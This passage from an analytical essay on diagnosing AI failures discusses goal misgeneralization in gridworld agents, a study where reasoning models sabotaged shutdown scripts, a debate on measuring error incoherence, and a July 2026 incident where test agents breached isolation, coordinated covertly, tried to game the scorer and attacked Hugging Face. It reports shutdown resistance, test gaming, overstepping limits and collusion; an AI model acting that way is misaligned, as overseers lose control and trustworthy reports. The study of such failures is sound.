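The cells for a wrong fixed objective have the weakest support. If MEDAL-ADR's objective is to follow, its lack of response to penalties would fit the prediction that more evidence doesn't help, but the published tests don't establish that objective. Retraining has better support. In CoinRun, a few randomly placed coins in training made a large difference, and Shah and colleagues report a clear case in a gridworld with monsters. An agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. It can pick up shields, and a monster that hits a shielded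 agent destroys both itself and the shield.

Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, so collecting shields was a good habit. In 200-step test episodes, they often destroyed every monster and then went on collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had seen what happens when the monsters are gone, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on the full 200 steps.

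But these were new agents, and repairing an existing one may be harder. Brown and Young's maze agents kept preferences from their first stage of training when nothing in the second stage penalized them. Added variety should therefore include situations where the old objective loses reward. Designers have to guess which situations those are, and Shah and colleagues point out that this is hard even for image classifiers.

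They suggest another approach that doesn't need the label. A system could keep track of many functions that all fit the training data and ask a human when their outputs differ. In the monster gridworld, "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters" would give different results once the last monster was gone. But a system that acts only when all the functions agree may ask too often, and one that averages them depends heavily on its prior.

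### Two ways to get the label wrong

An engineer who mistakes a wrong objective for lost competence might wait for a larger model to fix it, since scale often improves robustness. But if the objective is harmful, each new version may pursue it more effectively while also scoring higher on ordinary tasks, which would look like evidence that the repair was working.

The opposite mistake is to treat an inference error as a settled aim. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which Schlatter and colleagues asked reasoning models to work through a series of problems and to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looked like self-preservation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) found that most of this resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority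 over finishing the problems. Models that aimed to stay on no matter what should have kept resisting.

Treating those models as self-preserving would have led engineers to retrain them for a problem that a clearer prompt largely solved, and would have inflated estimates of how common self-preservation is. The retraining could even do harm. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann warn in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* that if a system knows enough about how people evaluate it, penalizing misbehavior can teach it which unwanted behaviors go unnoticed.

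Waiting for scale to fix a wrong objective is probably a worse mistake than treating an inference error as a wrong objective, because the harm can grow with the system's capability, while the second mistake mostly wastes effort. It therefore makes sense for developers to try an explicit instruction first, since this is quick and easy to undo, and to treat any harmful behavior that persists as a possible fixed objective before making the system more capable. A successful instruction doesn't make the system safe, because users often write ambiguous prompts, and a model that resolves the ambiguity by sabotaging its shutdown script is a hazard whatever the cause.

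### Are frontier failures systematic?

If the failures of advanced models were mostly random, wrong objectives would be less of a concern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by asking models the same questions at least 30 times each. They split the error into bias, the part that recurs across attempts, and variance, the part that changes between attempts. Their main measure is the share of error due to variance, summed over questions:

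$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum \text{variance}}{\sum \text{error}}.$$

A model that always picks the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose errors are all departures from its average behavior scores 1.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of error that came from variance. When the attempts at each question were split into shorter and longer ones, the longer ones were more incoherent, although accuracy was similar, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

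As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer moving step by step toward the minimum of a function. As these networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

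This split between bias and variance also predicts how much averaging will help. Averaging the answers from $E$ attempts divides the variance by $E$ and leaves the bias unchanged. If half of a model's error is variance, averaging ten attempts removes 45% of the error, and no number of attempts can remove more than half. Averaging works for exam answers but rarely for agents, because agents often can't undo their actions.

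Graham and colleagues object that the measure can rise as a model improves. For multiple-choice answers, let $p_m$ be the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and $p_g$ the share that give the right one. The error-incoherence on a question is then approximately

$$\frac{1-p_m}{1-p_g}.$$

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the maximum score of 1, while one that is right once and gives the same wrong answer the other eight times scores 0.125.

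The total over many questions can mislead in the same way. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The weaker model always gives the same wrong answer to 40 of them and gets each of the other 60 wrong once. Its error-incoherence is 60/460, or 13%. The stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to 5, gets 30 others wrong once each, and always gets the rest right. It departs from its usual answer half as often as the weaker model, but its error-incoherence is 30/80, or 38%.

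Graham and colleagues reanalyzed the hardest general-knowledge questions with four other measures, such as how often two attempts disagree. In each of three model families, all four measures fell from the smallest to the largest model. This seriously weakens the claim that larger models behave less coherently, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that their remaining errors are less consistent. The result for longer reasoning also looks more reliable, since accuracy hardly differed between the short and long attempts.

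Neither result measures how many failures come from wrong objectives, because bias can have any of the causes in the repair table. The maze learner that misreads five yellow lines goes to the gem every time, which is pure bias. A broken agent that always gets stuck in the same corner also shows pure bias, and a repeated wrong answer on a science exam usually reflects a false belief. And an agent that pursues a wrong objective clumsily will show a lot of variance.

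Hägele and colleagues divide bias into departures from the training objective and flaws in the objective itself. They think their tasks had no serious flaws in the objective, but worry that such flaws would dominate in tasks that have them.

Inconsistent answers can also come from a model that is coherent but indifferent. Graham and colleagues cite a study in which models had to choose which country's citizens to save. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. To avoid this problem, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions that were either high-stakes or had clear answers, and asked each model every question 20 times. Another model grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. The 16 OpenAI and Anthropic chat models averaged about 1.06 positions per question, which suggests that their answers are stable,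 though a stable position can still be wrong.

Models that researchers had deliberately fine-tuned to misbehave did much worse. One, trained to write insecure code, gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. It had also lost competence, since its score on a school mathematics test fell from 94% to 78%. Researchers use such models as stand-ins for systems with wrong goals, but a high rate of bad answers doesn't show that a model has a stable goal.

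### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the most serious recent case, and it doesn't look like random error. METR, which evaluates AI systems, examines why the agents did it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had worked out how to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

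The agents that acted alike were talking to each other and assigning tasks, so their choices weren't independent. Their similar behavior is therefore weaker evidence of a systematic cause than their number suggests. Tens of thousands of agents took the test, and most never joined the message board.

Many of the test's tasks were impossible to solve by the permitted method, and agents with such tasks started looking for ways to fool the scoring program. METR had AI analysts read the records of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The analysts found that 97 were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were trying to get solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 were trying to help their peers. An agent could have several aims, but understanding the scorer appeared to be the main one for about 60%.

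Lost competence is clearly the wrong label. Mistaken inference doesn't explain the main facts either, because the instructions specified the permitted method and agents often wrote that their actions were outside the task. METR found no case where an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task.

Some of the agents' beliefs were wrong, though. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, but thought the scorer would also check how they got them, which OpenAI's version did not do. They may also have taken messages from other agents as instructions, and one researcher pointed out that their training had included some collaboration.

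That leaves the objective of passing the test by any means. It fits most of the stated motives but not all of the behavior, because some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others. Several of these agents thought they had already ruined their chances, so they may have had little to lose. In an essay from Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot. A reader's comment on the essay offers a simpler explanation, that the system may just have been trying very hard to complete its task and found communication and concealment useful for that.

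Choosing between these readings is hard without knowing what the training rewarded. If it rewarded passing scores however the agents got them, the agents correctly learned a wrong reward, which isn't goal misgeneralization. More varied tasks under the same reward wouldn't fix that. If the training reliably penalized cheating and the agents cheated anyway when their tasks were impossible, goal misgeneralization is a better description, and training on impossible tasks might help.

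METR's investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine both questions after such incidents, and to check whether a developer's planned fixes address the cause.

The findings on motive are also tentative. The investigators didn't have time to check the classification in detail, and their AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these analysts often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reading about, which could make the motives look better than they were.

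A version of the devaluation test could help. Researchers could give agents an impossible task, tell them that no one will score it, and see whether they still investigate the scorer. Agents whose only goal is to pass should stop, while agents whose goal is to help their peers might continue if the peers' tasks are still scored. But the investigators couldn't run experiments on the model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and closed it even to its own researchers.
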